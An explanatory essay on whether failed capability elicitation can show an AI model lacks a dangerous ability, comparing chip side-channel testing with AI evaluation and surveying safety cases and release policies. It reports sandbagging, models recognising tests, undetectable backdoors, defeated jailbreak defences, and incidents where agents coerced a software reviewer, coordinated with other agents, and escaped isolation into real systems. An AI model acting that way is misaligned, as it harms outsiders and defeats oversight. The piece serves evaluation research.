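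Doubts about the premises add up. If each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If the test always misses the ability when any premise is false, its miss rate is at least 27%, however many times the tester repeats it. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability could not lower that estimate below about 21% after any number of failed attempts.

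### The dispute over existence proofs

Sceptics say that eliciting an ability proves a model has it, but they see no equivalent way to prove that a model lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed attempt on its own is not even strong evidence that the ability is absent. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance, and they don't think more thorough testing can solve this as long as evaluators judge models by their behaviour.

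Mahran (2026) proves a version of this claim in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, it could in principle give exactly the weaker model's answers. No behavioural test could then tell the two models apart, however hard the questions or careful the grading. The miss rate against a model that does this is 100%, so a failed attempt should not change the evaluator's belief.

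The proof shows that a perfect disguise is possible, but not that a real model could work out how to produce one. To do so, it would have to know how the weaker model answers every question. Mahran also treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, so the proof leaves open whether fine-tuning would remove the disguise. Mahran concludes that if a developer's safety case relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability, the developer has to assume that the model cooperated.

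Redwood Research's argument is also conditional, and the two sides partly agree about human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess this risk if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators might be better if only they could fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. Redwood Research compares testers with attackers in essentially the same way. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is practical. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would overlook important threats or fail to bring out abilities, and they doubted that evaluators could match a state or that developers could keep the weights from being stolen.

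The two sides disagree more about what a model might do on its own. To assess that, evaluators need to know the most the model can do, even if no person could get it to do it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers have brought out a model's full abilities in this sense. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question, which means experiments can at least partly answer it.

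Both sides agree that training on human examples stops working once no person can demonstrate or judge the task, so the dispute is mainly about models that might underperform on tasks people can still do or grade. In such cases, the experiments with planted abilities give some support to Redwood Research's position, although abilities that a model hides strategically may be harder to bring out.

The two sides also disagree about what a developer should do when a premise is uncertain. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Redwood Research thinks that, in the near term, companies may use simplifying approximations if they state them clearly and have good reasons for them. Two evaluators could agree that a failed test leaves a 5% chance of a dangerous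 ability and still disagree about whether the developer may go ahead.

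## Where the comparison between chips and AI models holds and where it fails

Side-channel researchers and AI evaluators have both written a great deal about tests that miss what is there. No publication seems to compare the two kinds of test directly, so the comparison below combines two separate literatures. Two recent papers come closest to linking them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses ideas from cryptography to prove what testers can't learn about an AI model from its answers alone. *SoK* (2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, lists AI components among the things that strain the scheme, because a laboratory evaluates one fixed configuration at one point in time.

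### What carries over

In both fields, a weak search makes the target look safer than it is. The information an evaluator extracts from a chip is only a lower limit on what the chip leaks. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower limit on the harm a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

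Inside access also helps in evaluating both chips and AI models. Bronchain and Standaert used the source code and the random numbers to separate the protections on ANSSI's AES implementation. Che and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge by changing models' weights where prompts had recovered very little.

Srivastava shows how badly a tester without inside access can do when the dangerous condition is rare in testing and common in use. One of the examples is a self-driving car that testers hardly ever try in snow. If both a safe and an unsafe version of the car are equally likely, then for any way of estimating the failure rate in use,

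average error ≥ (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

Here *m* is the number of random test trips, ε the share of test trips with snow, δ the share of the owner's trips with snow, and L the difference in failure rate between snow and clear weather. Suppose one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, the owner drives only in snow, and the unsafe car always fails in snow but never in clear weather. After 100 test trips, there is a 90% chance that the testers have seen no snow. The formula gives an average error of at least 23 percentage points. The actual error in this case is about 45 points, because testers who have seen no snow can only guess. They would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once.

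A tester with inside access may be able to use a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal signals, to tell which condition the model is in. If the tester also has samples from real use, the number of samples needed depends on the probe's accuracy and no longer on how rare the condition was in testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, about 15,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. With a probe that is right 60% of the time, Srivastava's formula gives about 250,000. How much access helps therefore depends on how well the tester can use it, as in the ANSSI case, where an attack that had full access but did not use the shuffling order needed far more measurements.

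Combining methods can find what a single method misses. The best attacks on ANSSI's AES combined information from many values inside the computation. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid knowledge about weapons of mass destruction in AI models and found that combinations of methods worked quite well even on the more resistant, circuit-broken models. Programming ability was harder to recover. According to a summary of the paper, only fine-tuning and training against refusals brought it out in the circuit-broken models, so a tester who could not train the model would probably have missed it.

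Results can also become outdated in both fields. EUCLEAK broke chips that had been passing evaluations for years, and Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited hidden abilities from AI models long after release. But testers have to get better performance from the same model to show that a result is outdated, and AISI has not yet done that for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

### What differs

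| | Side-channel evaluation | Capability elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the search | A key of known length | An ability with no agreed unit |
| How testers check their methods | They set the key themselves | They plant an ability, which may not resemble a natural one |
| Measure of what is there | Bits of information per measurement | Scores on chosen tasks |
| Upper limit | Estimates and, for masked chips, proofs | None that covers everything a model can do |
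| Effect of preparation | Profiling leaves the chip as it was | Fine-tuning changes the model |
| Reaction to the test | None | The model may recognise the test |
| Partial progress | The right key's position in the list | Steps completed |

An evaluator who sets a chip's key knows exactly what a successful attack has to produce, and anyone can check a recovered key by using it to decrypt a message. A model's ability is harder to define. Whether a model "can break into a company network" depends on the network, the time allowed, the help it gets from people and how often it has to succeed, so two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model has the ability.

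Testers also learn less from a success with an AI model than from a success with a chip. A key that works in the laboratory works wherever the chip's owner uses it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can statistically predict a model's results on similar tasks from the same set, but consider it unclear how far an ability carries over to other settings.

Another difference is that a chip leaks in the same way whether or not an evaluator is measuring it, whereas an AI model, as Srivastava notes, may detect that it is being evaluated and behave more safely than it does in use.

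### Why proofs are available for chips

The limits on what a chip leaks, including those proved for masked chips, apply to every attacker because all attackers must get their information from the same noisy measurements. If each measurement reveals very little, even a very skilled attacker needs many of them.

Unlike masked chips, AI models have no published bound on what a tester might bring out. A new prompt or scaffold may reveal far more ability than the last one did, and we know of no quantity that limits the improvement in advance.

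Some proofs about AI testing support the opposite conclusion. Srivastava shows that, under a common assumption in cryptography, a model could contain unsafe behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power could distinguish from safe behaviour by asking questions. The behaviour would appear only in use, when someone had secret information that the tester lacked. Like Mahran's proof about perfect disguises, this proof shows only that such a model is possible.

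The practical position has not changed much in a year. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the sentence word for word. It adds that established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

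### Image classifiers, a case in between

Research on image classifiers, models that label pictures, moved within a few years from citing failed attacks as evidence to giving proofs, but only for a narrow question. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences and reported that attacks on them had failed.

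In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. None came with a proof, and all were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which attackers normally use to work out how to alter an image to fool the classifier. The usual attacks therefore failed, though the classifiers were still vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around the interference and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. The earlier testers had wrongly concluded that the defences were secure because their own attacks failed, much like an evaluator who looks at the shares of a masked chip one at a time and finds no leak.

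Other researchers looked for guarantees that would cover attacks nobody had invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had a classifier label many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and used the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p*, which must be more than one half, no change smaller than

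R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

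On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method guaranteed the right label for 49% of pictures against any change smaller than 0.5. By 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised the figure to 71%. But a change of 0.5 is small. Spreading it equally over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical test picture would shift each value by only about a third of one brightness level out of 256. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture.

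The guarantee is possible because researchers defined the question precisely, fixing the picture, the right label and the size of the change. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon can't fix the inputs or the right output this way.

Defences for language models have gone through something similar to the events of 2018. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. New attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

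### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Profiling a chip gives a side-channel evaluator a better description of it without changing the chip, whereas fine-tuning an AI model changes the model. If its score then rises, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

The difference affects how much an attacker would need. A hidden ability may come out after a few examples, while teaching a new one takes more information. But Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that both kinds of training can raise it afterwards. They propose a measure of how much useful information the model took from the training examples, called the excess description length (EDL):

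EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L

Each ℓ is the model's loss on one training example, in bits, just before it trains on that example. The loss is low if the model gave the right answer a high probability. L is the average loss on new examples after training, and *n* is the number of training examples. The formula adds up how much worse the model did during training than after it.

Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end up answering new questions perfectly. The first model needs one example to understand what the tester wants and makes no mistakes after that, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second model's loss falls steadily from 1 bit to zero over the 1,000 questions, so its EDL is about 500 bits. The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, but the first probably had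 the ability already and the second probably learned it during training.

Donoway and colleagues also look at how the information gained per example changes as the training set grows. The gain falls from the start when training reveals an ability the model already has, but it may rise at first when training teaches a new one, because the model needs several pieces of knowledge before it can use any of them on new questions. They report this pattern in arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). When they taught a model a related skill in advance, training on the target task only had to reveal the ability rather than teach it, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

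Other results confirm that it can take very little to reveal an ability. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap. Ten parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 320 bits, which is very little room for a new skill.

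EDL has limits as a test. A model's EDL depends on the training procedure, so evaluators can compare two models only if they train them in the same way. The theory covers training on worked examples and has not yet been extended to reinforcement learning. EDL also measures how well a model predicts answers, whether or not the model understands the subject.

EDL is little help in interpreting a failed attempt. If fine-tuning does not improve the model's answers to new questions, the EDL is close to zero. Donoway and colleagues get the same value when they consider training on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. A value near zero could mean that the model lacks the ability and could not learn it from those examples, or that it has the ability but the examples were too poor to bring it out.

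### What partial progress is worth

When a side-channel attack fails to recover the key, the correct key's rank among the candidates can still be useful to the evaluator. Researchers can also reconstruct a complete key from fragments of secret information. For example, Azouaoui and colleagues report that an attacker can recover an elliptic-curve signing key from 4 bits of each of 140 secret random numbers.

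On a test network, the nearest counterpart is the number of steps a model completes. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. A step count is better evidence than a bare failure, because a model that often reaches step 22 is more worrying than one that never gets past step 2. But it does not measure how hard the other ten steps are. If the model had a 90% chance of completing each of them, independently, it would finish about 35% of the time from there. If it could not do one of them at all, it would never finish.

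An average can also hide successes. A model that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that finishes half the time and otherwise stops at step 12. Chip evaluators who summarise a set of key positions have the same problem, but each position corresponds to a known amount of computing. A network's designers choose which steps to count, and a different route through the network might skip some of them.

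Step counts are more useful for comparing two models on the same network, or one model with different token budgets. Even then, a model that gets stuck at an early step may be good at the later ones, as with Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower.

### When the search itself is dangerous

An evaluator searching for the worst-case side-channel attack can use every available advantage with little risk to anyone outside the laboratory. The main danger comes later, if someone copies the attack. An AI agent, however, can do harm during the test.

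AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened in July 2026. AISI was testing seven models on hacking challenges in two simulated networks, over 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused the code.

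AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

AISI blames some of this on its own set-up. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. But some agents also went beyond the task when their instructions were correct.

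The runs in this incident were also not independent, which violates a common statistical assumption. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. An evaluator who treated the runs as separate attempts could have drawn the wrong conclusion from their success rate. Measurements of a chip can be correlated too, but not through instructions left during earlier measurements.

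AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

Restricting what a model can access during testing makes the test safer but could also weaken the search for what the model can do. A real attacker has the whole internet, so a model that fails with restricted access may have failed because of the restrictions. AISI wants controls precise enough to keep the tests realistic. Evaluators who report a failure under such controls should also report what they blocked, just as a side-channel evaluator should report which advantages the test attacker lacked.

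*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Keeping a method secret, as Common Criteria laboratories do with their list of attacks, may prevent misuse, but outsiders then have to rely on the tester's account of how strong the failed attempt was.

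## How failed elicitation is used in release decisions and regulation

When testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. It can treat the failure as evidence of safety, allow for some error, add protections in case the testers missed something, or hold the model back. Companies have mostly made this choice under policies they wrote themselves. Since 2025 the European Union has also had a code of practice that covers elicitation.

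### The inability argument

In industries such as nuclear power, engineers justify decisions like this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the case when development begins and keep it current until the system goes out of service.

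The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one, with the caveat that a case built this way might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument in detail for hacking. Their template is a chain of claims, each of which depends on the one after it:

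1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model can't enable even the simplest attacks that would cause serious harm. In the main example, it can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. The model can't reach a set score on two proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. Both are collections of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
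4. The model scored below that level when testers ran the exercises.
5. The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the scenario calls for.

The second claim saves a lot of work, because a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with hard ones either. But it applies only to attacks that people can foresee. For attacks they can't foresee, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They point out that harm could come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the weights can no longer withdraw the model.

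The third claim requires knowing how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises. Experiments are the best way to find out, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers.

The fifth claim lets testers infer from a failed run that anything a realistic attacker might try would also fail. Goemans and colleagues say it could be false for two reasons: the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model was sandbagging. How hard testers have to try depends on the attacker in the scenario. Limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is a novice. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should give the model tools and scaffolds and fine-tune it. They should keep improving all of these on a practice set until they see no more spurious failures and the gains become small. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably improve performance by a large amount.

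Testers who follow this rule can still miss an unpublished method, just as laboratories working from a list of known attacks missed the timing leak in Infineon's chips. To support the claim, a developer can offer records of the runs for independent review, compliance with outside guidelines, audits, and fine-tuning results. This evidence shows how carefully the testers worked, but not how often they miss an ability that is there. They could estimate that rate by testing models with planted abilities.

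Goemans and colleagues list objections, or "defeaters", to their own argument. One is that some people who find better elicitation methods will keep them secret. Another is that a state may have private data on software flaws that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the testers'. They answer both by setting the thresholds conservatively. In 2024, they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They also assume, without support, that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons testers might fail to elicit a capability the model has.

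The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should give each claim a probability and carry these probabilities through to the conclusion. That would show how small doubts add up, as they do with the premises of Redwood Research's upper-bound argument.

### Allowing for a weak attempt

The most direct way to set a conservative threshold is to place it below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could do 60% of a set of tasks, and the developer thinks better elicitation might add up to 20 percentage points. The developer can then act when the measured score reaches 40%.

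Setting a threshold below the dangerous level works only if the developer has a reasonable idea of how large the elicitation gap might be. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget raised the estimated time horizon about sevenfold, so a threshold at half the dangerous level would not have covered the gap.

A developer can also leave the threshold where it is and require results to be well below it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, took this approach. It allowed Anthropic to release a model under its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model just below a threshold did not qualify, and neither did one whose position was uncertain. The policy did not set the margin as a single number, so Anthropic had to judge what was far enough.

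Repeated testing takes into account elicitation methods that appear after release. It helps most while the company still controls the model and can add protections, because the company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

The most cautious option is to treat the model as capable until there is good evidence that it isn't. Suppose that after a failed elicitation attempt there is still a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the ability would cause harm costing 100 times as much as the protections. The expected harm is then five times the cost of the protections, so adding them is worthwhile if they work. They would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The drawback is that most models in this position would be harmless, and their users would face restrictions with no benefit.

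### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic took the cautious option when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy had several sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had been at ASL-2. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

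Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company decided to prepare ASL-3 protections before it knew whether it needed them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice. But it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold.

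Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Some of Anthropic's outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. It noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

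Under the protections, other AI models checked what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

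The decision still relied on a claim about what the model could not do, but at a higher capability level. The policy required Anthropic to check that a model released under ASL-3 did not need the stronger ASL-4, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not. Critics objected that outsiders could not assess this conclusion. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition.

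Anthropic could be cautious partly because the protections were ready. A developer with the same doubts and no protections would have had to delay the release or accept the risk.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Filters like those Anthropic used protect a model only while its developer controls access to it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing requests. So before releasing the weights, the developer has to estimate what the strongest attacker could do with them.

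OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with other models on tests of dangerous abilities. As in a worst-case evaluation of a chip, the testers acted as attackers, using the strongest means available to them.

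Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level for biology and cybersecurity in OpenAI's classification. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download. They concluded that it might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance it. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

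The comparison with o3 supports an inability argument only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly. If the tests are poor stand-ins for real attacks, OpenAI may have misjudged both models in the same way. The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because an attacker who can already download something nearly as good gains little from gpt-oss, even if gpt-oss is dangerous. But if every developer argues this way, many small gains for attackers can add up to a large one.

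The baseline for comparison has also been rising quickly. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The study covered only two kinds of danger, and OpenAI was testing its own model. The result also may not hold against methods better than those of 2025, and the weights will still be available when such methods exist. Still, it is much stronger evidence than a failure with prompts alone, since fine-tuning is what a serious attacker would try.

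### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for the most advanced, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with models in the stricter class.

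Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may demonstrate compliance in another way. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission was to start enforcing them only a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter deals with elicitation. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods have to:

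- keep both under-elicitation and deception by the model to a minimum;
- match what people who might misuse the model could do;
- match the way the developer expects people to use it.

The examples include adjusting the computing power a model may use during a test, its tools and scaffold, the prompts, and fine-tuning.

The duty to match potential attackers resembles Redwood Research's comparison between testers and the people they stand in for. The duty to match expected use guards against testing a model without the tools its users will have.

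These duties concern the quality of the search and do not set a maximum miss rate or a minimum token budget. A fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens would have become too small within a couple of years, whereas the "state of the art" standard changes with the field. But a developer can meet that standard and still miss an ability if everyone else's methods would miss it too.

The institute also compared how eight developers, including OpenAI and Alibaba, report their elicitation. Anthropic, for example, reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results from five attempts per task in some weapons tests.

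According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 of the code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the company can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The judgement of similarity rests partly on benchmark scores, so a weakly tested model could look similar to a safe one and avoid the outside test that would have revealed the difference.

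### Company policies in late 2026

Anthropic released a substantially different version of its policy on 24 February 2026. It had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had hoped that fixed thresholds would make clear to the whole industry when to act. It found instead that models could be in a "zone of ambiguity" around those thresholds, according to the news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

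Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is organised around regular risk reports and includes rules for their external review. It covers the ASLs in an appendix. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic openly discusses the possibility of underestimating its models' abilities. The first main claim in the section on models that might act against people's wishes is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic then lists the ways this assessment could be wrong: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

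Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses a time-based margin. The company sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a model triggers a warning before it could reach a critical level between two rounds of testing. Faster progress requires a larger margin. If abilities double every 40 to 50 days, as the time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks recently did, an alert at a quarter of the critical level would give a company only 80 to 100 days.

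#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

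In August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's early test results were so strong that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic had been in the same position with Opus 4, but OpenAI resolved its doubt within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer.

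Irregular, an outside tester, got a lower result. It concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two laboratories used different targets, so their findings are compatible. But someone who had seen only Irregular's failed attempts could reasonably have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

AISI ran its tests on the Zero Energy network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, three months later. Constantin reports that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet the Critical threshold. The network was a suitable test for the second condition because, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its security design.

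The configuration error made the test easier than a real attack, and Thesis9 points out that there was also no security team watching the network. AISI ran the test with the safeguards off, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

The two Astra models' successes confirmed their ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the network is consistent with OpenAI's rating of High, one level lower, but can't confirm it. Tests that models fail are also getting harder to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

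### Would a strict standard block every release?

Goemans and colleagues' safety case has to show that a model's risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to prove that the model lacks an ability. If regulators demanded such proof, developers could never release an advanced model, even a harmless one. Goemans and colleagues leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, given the model's benefits.

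Precautionary classification also weakens the objection, because a developer that can't prove its model lacks a dangerous ability can still release it with safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra did have the dangerous ability and still planned to release it, with safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking skills.

The developer then has to show that the protections work, and much of the evidence is again failed attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests would still have had to get past other safeguards. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective ways around the filters on Opus 4, which the company says it fixed. Nobody knows how many others the testers missed. So the protections reduce the risk from an undetected ability, but judging how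 well they work also means interpreting an unsuccessful search.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This suggests that at least one leading developer considers a temporary block on releases tolerable. However, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so the pause is not evidence of how a binding standard would work.

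### Who decides how hard to search?

The opposite objection is that the standards are too weak because developers test their own models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the model does badly. Chip vendors had a similar incentive, and they chose weaker laboratories that passed more products. A developer can also stop early, use a small token budget or skip fine-tuning, and still truthfully report that its testers found nothing.

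Outside testers sometimes find what a developer's tests did not. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet. In a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, and both measured inclination rather than ability. Still, OpenAI's result alone would have given too favourable a picture of the model.

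The usual response is to bring in outside reviewers. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see the elicitation report and the records of individual runs. The EU's code requires external evaluators, and Anthropic's current policy provides for external review of its risk reports. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. These measures help most when the outsiders can run their own tests with deep access to the model, because a reviewer who only reads the developer's report may not notice what the developer never tried.

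Developers sometimes rate their models higher than they have to. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections without knowing that the model needed them, and OpenAI put Astra at its highest level before AISI had published any result on Zero Energy. But both companies had protections ready and could still release their models, so these ratings tested their honesty less than ratings that would have blocked release.

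Developers may also have a safety reason to limit the search. OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards during internal hacking tests so that testers could see the models' full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. Regulators who require a stronger search will therefore also have to require a secure place to run it.
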